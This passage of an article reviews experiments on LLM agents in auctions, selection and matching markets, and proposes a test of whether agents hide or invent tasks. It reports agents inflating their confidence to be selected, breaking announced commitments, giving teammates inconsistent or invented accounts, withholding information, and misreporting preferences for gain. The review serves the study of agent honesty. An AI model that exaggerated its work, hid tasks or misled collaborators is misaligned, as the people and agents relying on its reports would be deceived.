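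Newer models can also ask for too much. In November, Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models in an auction with three buyers and three sellers, who each name one price. Trades take place at the midpoint of the buyer's and seller's prices, so a seller can gain by asking for more than its cost, but if it asks for too much there is no trade. When the agents knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains over 30 markets, and Grok 4.7 achieved 97.4%. When they knew the exact figures, the shares fell to 64.1% and 62.1%, because the agents demanded prices that prevented worthwhile trades. A postman that hides every shared letter likewise risks leaving no deal to make.

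### False claims about work

The closest experiment to a test of false task lists involves agents that compete for work. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), six agents search the web to answer a query. Each reports how confident it is that its result is relevant, and a coordinator selects the two most confident agents. The agents were two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The 200 queries produced 1,200 reports under each payment rule.

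When the agents' payoff depended on being selected, they raised their reported confidence by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a neutral request to report again. Of the agents eligible to cross the selection cutoff, 95.8% did so. Zhou and colleagues then added a payment for accuracy that, on its own, would make honest reporting the best choice. The average exaggeration fell to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

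The accuracy payment was too weak because its penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration. Suppose selection is worth 0.1 to an agent that must raise its report by 0.2 to be selected. If the accuracy payment has a weight of 1, the exaggeration reduces that payment by 0.2² = 0.04, so the agent gains 0.06 by lying.

Zhou and colleagues also gave the agents a calculator that showed the expected payoff of every possible report but left the choice to them. Under the accuracy payment, 75.3% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff, more than without the calculator. Under two other rules, which subtract the value of being selected from an agent's payment, 2.1% and 0.8% did. One of these two rules also charges an agent for the loss its selection causes the others, as the Clarke tax does. The calculator thus seems to have helped agents find a profitable lie when there was one and recognize that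 honesty was best when there wasn't. Zhou and colleagues did not test these two rules without the calculator, so the models might not have worked out on their own that they should be honest. Both rules also require the coordinator to know exactly how much each agent values being selected.

Unlike a postman, who lies about which jobs exist, these agents exaggerate how good their work is. There seems to be no published experiment in which language-model agents declare task lists and can hide real tasks or invent false ones. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) cites Rosenschein and Zlotkin's classification of domains and reports a test in which three agents divide resources, but only 4.2% of the runs succeeded.

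Agents working in teams also withhold and distort information in longer projects. *SCARCE* (2026), a study of coding agents that negotiate over shared work, describes agents that give two teammates inconsistent accounts in private channels, by inventing or omitting information. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents were told to maximize the group's revenue and could send one another information at no cost, but some withheld or delayed it. An agent might therefore leave a job off its list for no strategic reason, so an experiment on hidden tasks has to include cases where hiding them doesn't benefit the agent.

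### Breaking an agreement

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) defines a broken commitment as a specific public statement of what an agent will do, followed by a final action that violates it without warning, retraction or renegotiation. An agent can break a commitment without having lied about its costs or tasks.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) reports on nine models in six one-shot games with three to five players and non-binding promises. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. However, the experimenters assigned the promises, and a model might treat a promise it made itself differently.

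*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in July, reports a second experiment, in which the agents made their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds, with 20 trials of each of 126 combinations of game and models. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements in a game where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Llama broke 98.6% of its announcements in a game about a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than half the players go. In the cases with the most broken announcements, the agents had already written down their intention to deviate in more than 90% of the breaches.

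Experience changed some of this behaviour. In a game where diners split the bill equally, Claude always ordered something other than what it had announced in the first round, but did so only 6% of the time in the second. Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements in the same game, but it usually announced an expensive meal and ordered a cheap one, which benefited everybody. A high rate of broken announcements therefore doesn't necessarily mean that agents are exploiting one another.

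If nobody enforced the postmen's deals, all-or-nothing deals would be especially fragile. On the star map, if agent 2 lost the draw, it would save 10 units by breaking the deal and delivering only its own letters. The announcements in these games are weaker than a negotiated deal, so the experiments don't show how often agents would break one.

### Whether honest rules produce honest agents

Models can behave differently under the same incentive-compatible rule. In August, Albayaydh and Zhao tested two models in 30 auctions each, under a rule that makes an honest bid best whatever the others do. One model bid its exact value every time. The other did so only once, although its bids were usually close. Despite these deviations, the item went to the right bidder in every auction.

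How the designer presents the rule also matters. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compared two auctions that have the same outcome if everyone plays correctly. In one, three bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In the other, the price rises and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay in. Bidders valued the item at $0 to $49. On average, Gemma 3 27B bid $5.30 too low in the sealed auction and $0.30 too low in the rising one. For GPT-4o, the error fell from $3.30 to $0.50.

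Zhu and colleagues also asked models to rank schools under a rule that rewards honest rankings. A short explanation of why honesty was safe cut the average error from 4.2% to 0.2%, while instructions to plan ahead or think about opponents' beliefs made play worse overall. The researchers deliberately used older models that still made mistakes. More capable models already played almost honestly, so better explanations would help them less.

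In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (June 2026), Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino tested whether agents are honest under rules that make honesty the best strategy, and whether they find profitable lies under other rules. Five agents ranked five possible partners, such as job seekers ranking companies, and every agent knew everyone's preferences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played 100 trials in every setting. Under two of the rules that make honesty best, most truth-telling rates were close to 100%. Under one of these two, the rate averaged 95% with preferences for which people had been honest only about 55% of the time. But under a third rule that makes honesty best, Gemini's rate was mostly between 70% and 90%.

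The agents also found a simple way to gain by lying under the "Boston" rule, which fills each place as far as possible with applicants who ranked it first. An applicant who ranks a popular place first and fails to get it may find its second choice already filled, so it can do better by ranking a safer option first. Many agents did this, and those that lied often got a match they preferred. Lying could also help in some cases under a more complicated rule, but there false rankings often left the liar with a worse match.

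### How to test the theory of task lists

The theory of task-oriented domains predicts when each of the three kinds of lie should benefit the liar, so a language-model experiment could use the encounters in the table. In each encounter the other agent is honest, and the figures are the liar's expected utilities.

| Liar's position | Type of deal | Lie | If honest | If it lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
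| Star map, letters for x, y and w | all-or-nothing | hides y | 3 | 3.75 |
| Star map, letters for y and w | all-or-nothing | hides y | 3 | 1.25 |
| Star map, letters for x, y and w | coin toss over shared houses only | hides y | 3 | 1 |
| Map with three routes, higher stand-alone cost | all-or-nothing | decoy for h | 1.5 | 1.72 |
| Forked road, letter for one house | all-or-nothing | decoy for the other agent's house | 5 | 4 |
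| Two separate roads, letters for a and b | pure | phantom for c, beyond b | 3 | 4 |
| Two separate roads, letters for a and b | all-or-nothing | phantom for c, beyond b | 3 | 1.5 at most |

If agents respond to incentives, the agent with the higher stand-alone cost should hide shared work under all-or-nothing deals, and the other agent should not. That agent should stop hiding work when a coin toss decides only who does the shared tasks. The experimenters should swap the two positions between runs so that a difference between two models isn't mistaken for a difference between the positions. They could also make the workloads more equal. On a star map, this should reduce the motive to hide shared work, and remove it when the stand-alone costs are the same.

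An agent that lies equally often in every row is not responding to these incentives. An agent that is always honest may have missed the profitable lies or declined to use them. A calculator like Zhou and colleagues' could help tell which, because an agent that is shown the payoff of every possible list and still declares its true tasks is giving up a gain it was shown.

Agents would probably not discover the hiding lie in the first row by trial and error. An honest agent's utility in each round is 0 or 16, depending on the lottery, and a lying agent's is 0 or 12. An experimenter would need nearly 1,000 rounds of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in average utility at the 5% significance level. An agent learning from its own results would have the same difficulty.

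Some lies under pure deals are much easier to learn. On the star map with only houses b and e, an agent that hides its letter for b gets 4 every time, while an honest agent gets 2 or 4 with equal probability. Agents that meet repeatedly should therefore learn sooner to hide tasks under pure deals than under lotteries, unless they calculate the payoffs.

The description of the rules could also affect the result. Hoshino and colleagues found that agents sometimes named a matching rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts mentioned neither. A model that has learned about task-oriented domains in the same way may repeat the 1996 theorem that, under all-or-nothing deals, hiding tasks never benefits the agent that hides them. Experimenters could give some agents that theorem and others the corrected result.
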